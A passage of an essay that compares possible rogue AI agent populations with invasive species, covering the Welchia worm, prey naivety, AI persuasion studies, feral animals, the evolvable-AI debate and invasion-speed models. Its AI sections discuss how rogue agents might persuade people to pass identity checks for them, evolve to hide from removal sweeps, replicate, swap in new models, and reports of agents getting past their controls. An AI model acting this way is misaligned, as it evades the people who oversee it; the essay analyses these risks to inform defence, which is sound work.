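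Rogue AIs could accumulate new enemies much faster than invasive plants do. Once a security company has a sample of a malicious program, it can send a signature, a pattern that identifies the program, to millions of machines within days. Signatures work poorly against agents that write a new attack for each target. Closing accounts and seizing servers works regardless of what the attack looks like, but someone first has to identify the accounts and servers the agents are using.

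### Welchia, a worm released against another worm

Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster, is a digital case of biological control. It appeared in August 2003, a week after Blaster. According to Microsoft, it sometimes failed to install the fix.

Welchia's side effects came mostly from the way it spread. When many computers on one network downloaded the fix at once, the traffic could bring the network down, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Air Canada passengers in Vancouver had to check in manually and that Welchia disrupted Kentucky's systems for Medicaid and food stamps. The US State Department shut down its network for nine hours in September. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reported that in some cases Welchia caused nearly as much trouble as Blaster.

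The US Navy's antivirus software had kept out Blaster but had no signature for Welchia, the worm meant to remove Blaster. The Navy was also still testing Microsoft's fix, because earlier fixes had caused problems. Welchia slowed web services on 50,000 Navy computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on a security mailing list that this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

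Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions (Poulsen, 2003). The infected machines scanned for new targets so aggressively that the institutions' intrusion detection systems flagged the unusual traffic and cut the machines off. These systems reacted to Welchia's behaviour, so they needed no signature for it. Such defences would probably be more useful than signatures against AI agents that keep changing their tools.

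Welchia's author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, a safeguard that a moth or a virus lacks. This limited how long it lasted but did not prevent the disruption in its first weeks. AI agents that hunt rogue ones could avoid most of Welchia's problems if they could not copy themselves and ran only on machines whose owners had agreed. But such restricted agents could not reach the neglected devices where a rogue population would have the fewest enemies.

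## Native species with no experience of the invader

An invader that has left its old enemies behind may also meet prey and competitors that fail to recognise or resist it because they have never dealt with anything like it. This failure, called naivety, helped one species of snake empty Guam's forests of birds. However, native animals that survive the first years often learn to cope quickly.

### Levels of naivety

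In 2007 the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman argued that prey can fail in several ways when they meet an unfamiliar predator. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) describes these failures. Completely naive prey don't recognise the predator, so they do nothing. Others recognise it but respond wrongly, for example by freezing, which may fool a hawk that hunts by sight but not a fox that follows a scent. Others respond correctly but not well enough, for example by running from a fox that is faster than they are. Ecologists later added overreaction, in which prey hide for so long that they eat too little.

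Most experiments test only whether animals recognize a predator. A researcher puts out the predator's scent and records whether they avoid it, but an animal that avoids the scent may still be too slow to escape the predator.

Prey can sometimes recognise a predator they have never met, because it resembles one they know or because its droppings smell of digested meat. Tammar wallabies on some Australian islands still respond to predatory mammals even though none live there, apparently because the islands have other kinds of predators. On islands with no predators at all, the wallabies have lost this ability.

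### The brown tree snake on Guam

Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, had no snakes that hunted birds until just after the Second World War, when brown tree snakes arrived by accident. According to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, at most ten snakes founded the population, and perhaps only one pregnant female. The snakes climb well and hunt at night, when birds are on their nests. By the 1980s they had spread across the island and reached densities of more than 50 per hectare (*Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals and consequences for management*).

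Ten species of insect-eating birds lived in Guam's forests before the snake came, and only two remain. The Mariana swiftlet survives in three caves, according to *Landscape-level bird loss increases the prevalence of honeydew-producing insects and non-native ants*. The Micronesian starling survives mainly around an air force base where staff trap the snakes. The loss probably affects the forest too, because birds are the main carriers of seeds for about 70% of its native tree species (*Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*). The snakes have also caused many power cuts and seriously poisoned young children.

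People were also slow to recognise the threat. Biologists suspected pesticides or disease until Julie Savidge showed in 1987 that birds had disappeared from each part of the island as the snake reached it.

Naivety was probably only part of the reason Guam's birds died out. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* distinguishes between prey that cannot defend themselves and predators that are too numerous, and Guam had both. The snakes also ate introduced lizards and rats, so they stayed numerous as the birds declined. With fewer snakes, the birds might have had time to adapt.

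### Are introduced predators worse than native ones?

In 2007 Pälvi Salo and colleagues pooled field experiments in which researchers added or removed predatory mammals and birds. Introduced predators suppressed their prey about twice as much as native predators did. Surprisingly, the effects were strongest in mainland Australia, where the introduced predators include foxes and cats, rather than on islands.

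Islands have still lost more species. Experiments can include only prey that still exist, and many of the most helpless island animals had already died out. Prey on a small island also have nowhere to retreat to, whereas Salo and colleagues thought that patches of safer habitat had softened the impact in Australia, according to Mongabay's *Invasive predators more harmful to biodiversity than native predators* (2007).

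Fresh waters are vulnerable for a similar reason. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* summarises Cox and Lima's argument that animals on land and in the sea have mixed repeatedly over their history and so have met many kinds of predator. Lakes and rivers are more isolated, so their fish have met fewer. Later experiments found naive prey in fresh water, but also in the sea, which the argument does not explain.

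It is more doubtful that prey stay naive. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) combined 134 experiments on how 36 species of small mammal react to the scent of predators living around them. The mammals were about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. Their wariness did not depend on how long ago the introduced predator had arrived or how much it differed from the native ones. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (2024) reports the same for foxes.

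These results are compatible with what happened on Guam, because every animal tested came from a population that had survived contact with the predator. Populations that failed to adapt were no longer there to test. Wallach and colleagues accept that prey are often naive at first but dispute that naivety persists for many generations, and the evidence on small land mammals supports their view.

### The knapweed experiments

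Native plants can also be naive to an invader. According to the novel weapons hypothesis, some invading plants succeed because they release chemicals that are new to the native plants, which have not evolved to tolerate them. Unlike enemy release, this mechanism gives the invader an advantage over its neighbours even if it has as many enemies as before.

Ragan Callaway and Erik Aschehoug tested the idea in 2000 with diffuse knapweed, a Eurasian weed that has overrun grasslands in western North America. They grew it alongside three grasses from its home region and three closely related grasses from North America. The knapweed stunted the American grasses much more. Adding activated carbon, which soaks up many organic chemicals, to the soil helped the American grasses but not the Eurasian ones, as one would expect if chemicals from the knapweed's roots had been stunting the American grasses.

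The comparison between related grasses is good evidence that shared history matters. The carbon result is weaker, because Jennifer Lau and colleagues showed in 2008 that activated carbon can change plant growth by itself.

### The dispute over catechin

In 2003 Harsh Bais and colleagues reported in *Science* that a related species, spotted knapweed, attacks other plants with catechin, a chemical its roots release. One form of catechin killed other plants in their tests. They also reported high levels of it in soil under the weed, more than twice as high in North America as in Europe.

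Other researchers could not find nearly as much. Amy Blair and colleagues concluded in 2006 that there was a lack of evidence that catechin played any ecological role in the invasion. The amount matters because a chemical that kills seedlings in a dish may do nothing in a field, where soil particles and microbes remove it. Supporters replied with new experiments, and *Phytotoxic Effects of (±)-Catechin In vitro, in Soil, and in the Field* reported harm to plants in all three settings. But adding catechin to a field shows only that it can be toxic at that dose, not that knapweed ever produces that much.

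*Science* published a correction to the 2003 paper. According to *Soil Biota Reduce Allelopathic Effects of the Invasive Eupatorium adenophorum*, the correction stated that the high and consistent soil levels could not be reproduced. *Understanding the Influence of Secondary Metabolites in Plant Invasion Strategies*, a 2024 review, still presents the soil measurements as compelling evidence.

Knapweed roots do release catechin, and enough of it can harm some plants. It may also affect soil bacteria. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* describes an experiment in which catechin slowed the bacteria that turn ammonium into nitrate, with a much stronger effect in soil from the invaded region than in soil from knapweed's native range. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the result doesn't show that catechin lets knapweed displace grasses.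 This uncertainty about catechin doesn't affect Callaway and Aschehoug's experiment, which involved a different knapweed and did not depend on any particular chemical.

The evidence for other supposed weapons has also been stronger in the laboratory than outdoors. Extracts of Himalayan balsam, an invader of European riverbanks, strongly inhibit other plants in laboratory tests. But in a field trial, more seeds germinated in soil the balsam had invaded than in uninvaded soil (*Impacts of the Invasive Impatiens glandulifera*).

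Garlic mustard, a European plant that has spread through North American woods, seems to harm trees indirectly. Most trees rely on mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and trade nutrients for sugar. Garlic mustard does not need these fungi and releases chemicals that suppress them. In 2006 Kristina Stinson and colleagues found that native tree seedlings grew less, and had fewer fungi in their roots, in soil where garlic mustard had been growing. Sterilising the soil removed the difference, which suggests that garlic mustard was harming the fungi rather than poisoning the trees. Two years later Callaway and colleagues found that garlic mustard suppressed American fungi more than European ones.

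### How quickly native species learn

Bandicoots are small Australian marsupials that dig up lawns at night. In *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, Carthey and Banks (2012) asked households beside Sydney's national parks how often they found fresh holes, and got about 200 usable replies. Households with dogs reported fewer holes than households without pets, while cats made no difference. Bandicoots may have learned to avoid dogs because dingoes, which are close relatives of dogs, have been in Australia for about 4,000 years, while feral cats have been there for only about 150. Another possible explanation is that cats roam, so a cat owner's garden is hardly more dangerous than the one next door. But *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that island bandicoots, unlike those on the mainland, were naive to dogs, which supports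 the historical explanation.

Learning can be much faster than that. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that burrowing bettongs, another small marsupial, became warier within 18 months of researchers exposing them to cats. Brushtail possums that had no experience of predators when they were released were avoiding cat urine a year later.

An animal can learn from an encounter only if it survives. Australians released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to control beetles. The toads carry a strong poison in their skin. The common planigale, a mouse-sized marsupial, usually survives its first attack on a toad and soon learns to leave toads alone. The northern quoll, a much larger relative, attacks toads big enough to kill it.

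Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Rick Shine used a single meal to train young captive quolls to avoid toads. In this method, called taste-aversion training, they fed the quolls a small dead toad laced with a drug that causes nausea. They then released trained and untrained quolls with radio collars in places where toads lived, and reported in 2010 that the trained quolls survived longer. Evolution is slower than training, but by 2006, red-bellied black snakes from areas with toads had become more resistant to toad poison and less willing to eat toads in fewer than 23 generations.

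Wariness can disappear just as fast. Conservationists moved some quolls to an island in 2003 to keep them safe from toads. The island had no dingoes or cats, and 13 years later the quolls there no longer avoided the scent of either.

### Persuasion as a possible novel weapon

Rogue AI agents that could not pass an identity check might persuade a person to pass it for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers in nearly 19,000 text conversations, mostly about policy. The debaters, who had chosen the issues and practised in advance, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

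About eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed debaters what the AI would have written in their place, brought no clear improvement. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that its advantage came from the quantity of information. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

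Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change the opinions of people who hadn't agreed to a debate. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the conversation allowed it. This shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller shift could easily be due to chance.

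Four in ten people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention the subject, even after the team added features to encourage conversations about economics. Those who did see it still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. People with the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

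Both studies found that AI was highly persuasive when people had a proper argument with it, but few people do this outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of such persuasion in the real world and found none.

That is reassuring about elections, but less so about rogue agents, which might need a lot of help from a few people rather than a slight shift in many. If they contacted 100,000 people and one in 10,000 agreed to rent them a server, they would have ten helpers. Human fraudsters already work this way. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did, though giving pennies to a famous charity is very different from renting a server for a stranger.

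AI persuasion also doesn't look very novel. It relies on facts and arguments, as debaters do, and loses its advantage when limited to human speed. People mostly seem to recognise it but resist it too weakly. Recognition may not help much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were.

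People are more naive about false claims. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Telling the model to be accurate greatly reduced the harm, but nobody would give rogue agents that instruction. Correcting people afterwards also worked, and would not need the agents' cooperation.

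### Studying the newcomer first

Guam's birds had no chance to learn about the snake before it arrived, but people can test AI models before any rogue population exists. They can also learn from milder versions of the threat, as the quolls did from a small dead toad. Reed Orchinik and David Rand reported in 2026 that a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people against political persuasion by AI.

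This is a large advantage, but it has limits. AI models change substantially within months, much faster than toads evolve, so training against one model may be less useful against the next. The debaters' experience also suggests that people can study an AI closely and still be unable to match it.

The knowledge must also reach the people who meet the agents. Even the OpenAI staff who wiped their agents' message board in July did not recognise what it was, which made them completely naive in Banks and Dickman's terms. Teaching the general public would help, but it is probably more urgent to train the people who control what agents need, such as the bank and cloud company employees who check customers' identities.

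## Evolution after introduction, and escaped domestic animals

Cane toads in Australia evolved to travel faster, while the snakes there evolved to leave them alone. Many introduced species change noticeably within a few decades because their new surroundings favour different traits. Domesticated animals that escape and form feral populations also evolve, and they are the closest biological parallel to something people made and then lost control of. In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher argued that AI systems could also escape human control and evolve.

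### The breeder's equation

Livestock breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

R = h² × S

S measures selection as the difference between the trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their young. R is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

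Suppose the toads in a population travel 20 metres a night on average, the ones that breed travel 40 metres, and the heritability is 0.25. The selection differential S is then 20 metres and the response R is 0.25 × 20 = 5 metres, so the next generation averages 25 metres. If the fast toads were fast only because they had eaten well, the heritability would be zero and their young would average 20 metres again, however strong the selection.

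### Why cane toads sped up

In the first decades after their release in 1935, cane toads spread by 1 to 15 kilometres a year. The front later advanced by 55 to 60 kilometres a year, according to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*. Toads in long-occupied areas move less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front move more than 200. If a generation takes about a year, this gap of 190 metres developed over roughly 75 generations, at 2.5 metres per generation. With a heritability of 0.25, the toads that bred at the front would have needed to move only about 10 metres a night farther than the average in each generation.

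The toads at the front sped up in Australia, rather than those in the old areas slowing down. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* shows this by comparing them with toads in their native American range and in Hawaii, where Australia's toads came from. Toads in both places move little, like those in Australia's old areas. Genes account for at least part of the difference, because young toads that researchers bred and raised under the same conditions still moved like their parents. Easier terrain may also explain some of the front's acceleration.

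Leg length is a less reliable sign of speed than it first seemed. In 2006 Benjamin Phillips and colleagues reported that the first toads to reach a site near Darwin had longer legs than those that came later, and that longer-legged toads travelled further. But *It is lonely at the front* reports that over the whole invasion, legs became shorter relative to body size and then longer again at the front. Long legs help a toad leap away from a predator but may be less suitable for weeks of steady travel. *The accelerating anuran* reports, based on film of toads hopping, that toads from front and long-settled populations moved differently even when raised in captivity.

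By the end of a wet season, slower toads have fallen behind, so toads at the front can mate only with other fast toads. Their young inherit speed from both parents, and the fastest of them make up the next season's front. Richard Shine and colleagues called this spatial sorting in 2011. As *Tumor Evolution in Space* explains, it does not require natural selection. The front would speed up even if fast toads had fewer young than slow ones.

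The toads' speed seems to harm them. Gregory Brown and colleagues found in 2007 that about a tenth of the large toads near the invasion front had arthritis of the spine. A trait may therefore be common at the edge of an invasion because it gets animals there, even if it does them little good once they arrive.

### Adapting to a new climate

*Drosophila subobscura*, a small European fruit fly, spread through parts of North and South America in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In Europe, flies from further north have larger wings. Researchers found no such gradient in North America about a decade after the fly arrived, but Raymond Huey and colleagues found one after two decades. *Clinal variation as a tool to understand climate change* notes that it was as steep as the European gradient in females and shallower in males. In the American flies, a different part of the wing had lengthened. *Gene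 expression clines reveal local adaptation and associated trade-offs* reports that geographical gradients in the fly's traits and chromosomes have appeared separately on all three continents, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Purple loosestrife, a European marsh plant, reached the east coast of North America in the early nineteenth century and spread north into places with short summers. Plants there now flower earlier and at a smaller size. In a study published in 2013, Robert Colautti and Spencer Barrett grew northern and southern plants together at sites from Ontario to Virginia. Early flowering was a large advantage in the north, where summer ends before late plants can set seed. In the south it cut reproduction to about a third, because the plants stopped growing too soon. They estimated that in the north, flowering earlier mattered at least as much as escaping natural enemies.

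### How small founding groups can still adapt

The American fruit flies descend from very few colonists, as *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* points out. Marta Pascual and colleagues put the effective number that first reached the New World at 4 to 11. So small a group might seem to carry too little genetic variation for selection to work on, but the expected loss is modest. A random group of N unrelated founders keeps, on average, this share of the heritable variation in the population it came from:

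1 − 1/(2N)

Ten founders keep 95% of the source population's heterozygosity, a measure of genetic variation, and a single pair keeps 75%. The population loses the same proportion again in every generation it stays that small. If it remains at ten for 20 generations, it keeps only about 36%, whereas a population that grows quickly loses little after its founding. Fast-breeding invaders therefore have an advantage in adapting as well as in surviving their early years.

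Small founding groups often lack rare gene variants. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies in the original population, ten founders have about an 18% chance of bringing it with them. An invader can therefore adapt quickly by reshuffling common variants and still lack a rare one that it needs. Repeated introductions can supply the missing variants. Jason Kolbe and colleagues found in 2004 that brown anole lizards in Florida, which had arrived from Cuba at least eight times, were more genetically varied than lizards in any one native population.

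### Do invaders trade defence for growth?

A plant no longer exposed to the insects that eat it could benefit by putting less energy into toxins and more into growth. Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed in 1995 that invasive plants evolve this way. To test this, they grew purple loosestrife from New York and Switzerland side by side, and the American plants grew larger, as predicted.

The later loosestrife work suggests latitude as another explanation. Plants from further south flower later and grow larger, and New York is further south than Switzerland. Colautti and two colleagues warned in 2009 that many comparisons between native and introduced plants confuse the effect of latitude with a trade of defence for growth. When Erin Felker-Quinn and colleagues pooled the published tests in 2013, they found that introduced plants had often evolved but found little support for such a trade.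 It may happen in some species, but adaptation to climate has done better as a general explanation of why plants become invasive.

### What happens when domestic animals go feral

Escaped domestic animals keep traits that people bred into them for human purposes, and some of these are useful in the wild. Breeders selected pigs for large litters, for example, and feral sows still tend to have somewhat larger litters than wild boar. Other traits persist without any obvious use. Domestic pigs have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar of the same size, and in 1974 Dieter Kruska and Manfred Röhrs found that the brains of feral pigs in the Galápagos had not regained the lost size.

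Feral pigs can still look very much like wild boar. In the United States, much of the resemblance comes from interbreeding. Hunters released Eurasian boar there, and most feral pigs now descend from both boar and domestic pigs.

Cats needed to change less. People have seldom controlled which cats mate, so Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* calls them only partly domesticated. A feral cat's fear of people also comes mostly from its upbringing. Kittens that nobody handles in their first two months or so usually stay wary, but a feral cat's kitten can become an ordinary pet if people handle it early. A feral population can therefore behave very differently from its domestic ancestors before it has evolved.

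The chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai show how selection can change domestic animals after they escape. Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, and farm chickens later escaped and bred with them, many after hurricanes in 1982 and 1992. In 2016 Martin Johnsson and colleagues searched the birds' DNA for signs of recent selection. Most of the regions they found were not the ones that had changed during domestication. Some affect broodiness, a hen's tendency to stop laying and sit on her eggs. Farmers bred this out of many laying hens to get more eggs, but wild chicks don't hatch without it.

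The honeybees that escaped in Brazil were less domesticated. The geneticist Warwick Kerr had imported African queens in 1956, hoping to breed a bee better suited to the tropics than the European bees Brazilians kept. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper removed the grids that kept the queens in their hives, and 26 colonies escaped. African bees defend their nests fiercely and swarm often. They bred with European bees as they spread, but the European ancestry mostly disappeared. A 2017 study estimated that the bees in Brazil had about 84% African ancestry.

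Africanized honey bees reached Puerto Rico in 1994 and became gentle there within about a decade, while keeping most of their African ancestry. Arian Avalos and colleagues found signs in their DNA that selection had caused the change. A likely reason is that Puerto Rico is crowded and people destroy the colonies that sting them.

Feral animals do not simply return to the wild type. Selection can only act on the variants that the escaped animals carry, and breeding may have removed those of their wild ancestors. Feral animals also live in different surroundings from those ancestors. Kauai's chickens, for example, live among cars, gardens and tourists, without most of the predators of an Asian forest. When an old trait does return, different genes may produce it, much as the American flies evolved larger wings in a new way.

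### The argument that AI could go feral

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would have Darwinian effects on AI. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argued that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future agents will therefore have selfish tendencies that erode human control.

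Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry developed the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems get copied. In an "ecosystem" scenario, people control neither, and the systems that spread best become common. According to their abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in this scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

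Their evidence includes Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Tierra shows that digital evolution can produce parasitism without intelligence, though its environment was designed for programs to copy themselves.

AI systems could also evolve faster than animals because they can pass on what they learn. A toad's young do not inherit knowledge of a better route it has found, but an agent can write an improved method into its successor's instructions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much this matters. Members of a lineage choose between two actions, and chance determines which one succeeds in each generation. If the first succeeds 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest in the long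 run when 80% of its members choose it. A lineage that splits evenly grows about 18% less per generation.

Lo and Zhao compared three ways of closing such a gap after the environment changes. With natural selection alone, a better-adapted lineage has to displace the others, which can take arbitrarily long if it starts out rare. With inherited learning, every lineage moves towards the right mix and passes on its progress. Agents that also create several variants of themselves and keep the best one adapt even faster, if learning works well enough. But if they judge the variants by the wrong measure, trying more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct this error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes.

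The most important claim for rogue agents is that imperfect control selects for those that can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1% of the agents in a population are good at hiding. Each sweep by defenders removes 90% of the ordinary agents but only half of the hiders, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. Hiders make up about 5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 56% after three. If hiding depended on luck rather than an inherited ability, their share would stay at about 1%. Selection would also have no effect if the first sweep removed every agent, which is why Müller and colleagues want complete central control over reproduction.

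People in Puerto Rico also removed bee colonies imperfectly, but this seems to have produced gentler bees. Selection favours whatever avoids removal, so the outcome depends on how defenders choose their targets. If defenders mainly find AI agents that do obvious damage, selection will favour less noticeable ones, some of which will be less harmful and others only better hidden.

### The critics' replies

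The philosopher Maarten Boudry is the main critic. He and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, and he replied to the PNAS paper for general readers in Quillette with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He accepts that AI systems evolve in a loose sense but argues that people have domesticated them by choosing the helpful and obedient ones and discarding the rest.

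Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. But Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions have successors. He is right, and the same applies to nearly all current AI development.

Open-weight models are a harder case. The PNAS paper says that with so many people modifying them, their evolution "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them for many different traits rather than for selfishness. That seems a fair description of hobbyists and companies, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who would breed agents to evade removal. Boudry says the harm would then come from human intentions,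 but the agents would still have the trait after escaping. Feral pigs, for example, have kept some of the fertility that farmers bred into them.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which do not make a cow harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tools. They got past their controls while working on exercises, even though they had no evolved drive for survival.

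In July, PNAS published Boudry's shorter critique with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. One weakness of this comparison is that a rare flaw overlooked by a dog breeder affects only a few dogs, while one overlooked by an AI developer may be in every copy.

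The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive agents could gain leverage over people and eventually the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry says current models only imitate the deception in their training text, since none of them reproduces more by deceiving anyone. This is a good reason to doubt that the behaviour evolved, but it doesn't make the behaviour less useful to agents that escape.

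Boudry agrees that feral AI would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race, like the one with computer viruses, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. That rule is reasonable for species that have lived together for a long time, but it fails more often for introduced species, such as the brown tree snake, which wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds.

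Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a new "major transition", a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life. The biologist Rob Brooks accepts their evolutionary analysis but doubts this conclusion. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), he argues that growing complexity and cooperation also occur in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition.

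### Do identical copies vary enough?

Selection requires differences that offspring inherit. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* notes that in living things, errors in copying genes supply these differences. A computer normally copies a model's weights exactly. Copies can still behave differently by chance, but if none of that difference passes to the next copy, its heritability is zero and so is the response to selection.

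In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with the same weights can evolve through differences in their instructions alone. They gave 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it with one that had a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. No agent knew the payment rules, received any feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

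In a market where agents were fined for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In another, where agents paid for every token of output but not for mistakes, output fell by about half and accuracy fell to 10%. Some of the surviving prompts instructed the agent to be a silent calculator. Wrong answers were not rewarded, but agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so selection for short answers also favored wrong ones.

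Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with random removals and no market. Accuracy rose there too, from 38% to 67%, so the rewording itself may have favoured more careful prompts, although ten runs were too few to be sure. If it did, selection in the token market had to overcome that tendency, which makes the fall in accuracy there more convincing. Selection also worked quickly, as each run in that market replaced only about 48 agents, less than two and a half times the population size.

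The experiment shows that exact copies of a model can evolve through their prompts. It does not show that they would in the wild, because a program outside the agents did all the copying and always chose parents from the five most profitable agents. Prompts can make an agent more careful, more secretive or less willing to refuse, but they cannot give a small model the abilities of a large one.

A rogue population could get past those limits by replacing its model. Brooks compares AI systems that take in outside code to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated species. Agents that installed each new open-weight model as it appeared would gain human developers' improvements without having to evolve them. They could keep their notes and tools when they switched models. In the Hugging Face incident, new agents learned from messages that earlier ones had left.

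Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking before release whether a system can create new instances, pass on prompts, memories or tools, vary what it passes on, and reach outside computers or services, and whether selection acts on the resulting variants. Developers would also record which version descended from which, so that they could measure heritability directly by testing whether an agent's successors resemble their parent more than the rest of the population in how they hide, refuse or replicate.

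## How fast invasions spread

Evolution helped Australia's cane toads spread faster, but an invasion can accelerate even if the animals don't evolve. Its speed depends on how fast the population grows and how far individuals travel, especially the few that travel very far. Distance hardly matters on computer networks, where a worm's speed depends on how many machines it can infect and how long each attempt takes. The AI agents in the 2026 worm and replication tests spread far more slowly than the fastest ordinary worms, but they could adapt to different targets.

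### The steady front

In 1937 the British statistician Ronald Fisher calculated how fast a beneficial gene would spread through a population living along a line, such as a shore. In 1951 John Skellam applied similar mathematics to invading animals, including the muskrats that had escaped near Prague in 1905. The model combines growth with random movement:

∂N/∂t = rN × (1 − N/K) + D × ∂²N/∂x²

N is the population density at place x and time t, and the left side is the rate at which it changes. The first term on the right is growth, where r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room and K is the density at which growth stops. The second term is movement. ∂²N/∂x² is positive where a place holds fewer animals than its surroundings, so more wander in than out. D measures how quickly they wander, in square kilometres per year.

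Random movement alone doesn't get a population far, because wandering animals keep doubling back. With D at 50, the typical distance from the starting point is about 10 km after one year and only 100 km after a hundred. Growth changes this. Before crowding matters, the density at distance x from the release point is roughly proportional to:

e^(rt − x²/(4Dt))

Near the release point the exponent is positive, because growth has more than made up for the animals thinning out. Far away it is negative. The edge of the range lies roughly where the exponent is zero, at x = 2√(rD) × t, so the front advances at a constant speed:

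c = 2√(rD)

If the growth rate r is 1 per year and the diffusion coefficient D is 50 km² per year, the front moves about 14 km a year and covers 1,400 km in a century. Doubling the growth rate makes the front only 41% faster. The carrying capacity K does not appear in the formula because the few animals at the edge drive the advance, and they are not crowded.

If a range is a circle whose radius grows at a constant rate, the square root of its area should increase linearly with time. According to *Malthusian growth and dispersal in an infinite habitat*, Skellam found this pattern in the spread of muskrats. Sharov (1995), in *Diffusion Models*, compares the formula's predictions with observed speeds. Estimates of the muskrats' growth rate (r) run from 0.2 to 1.1 per year and estimates of their diffusion coefficient (D) from 51 to 230 km² per year, which together predict speeds of 6.4 to 31.8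 km a year. The observed speeds were 0.9 to 25.4 km a year.

Sharov considers this a good match. It is good for a formula with two parameters, but the predicted range is wide enough that observed speeds could easily fall within it, and the slowest muskrat spread was still well below it.

### When a few individuals travel very far

The model assumes that the distances animals travel follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very long journeys are almost impossible. Real measurements usually show more individuals staying close to home than the bell curve predicts, and also more going very far.

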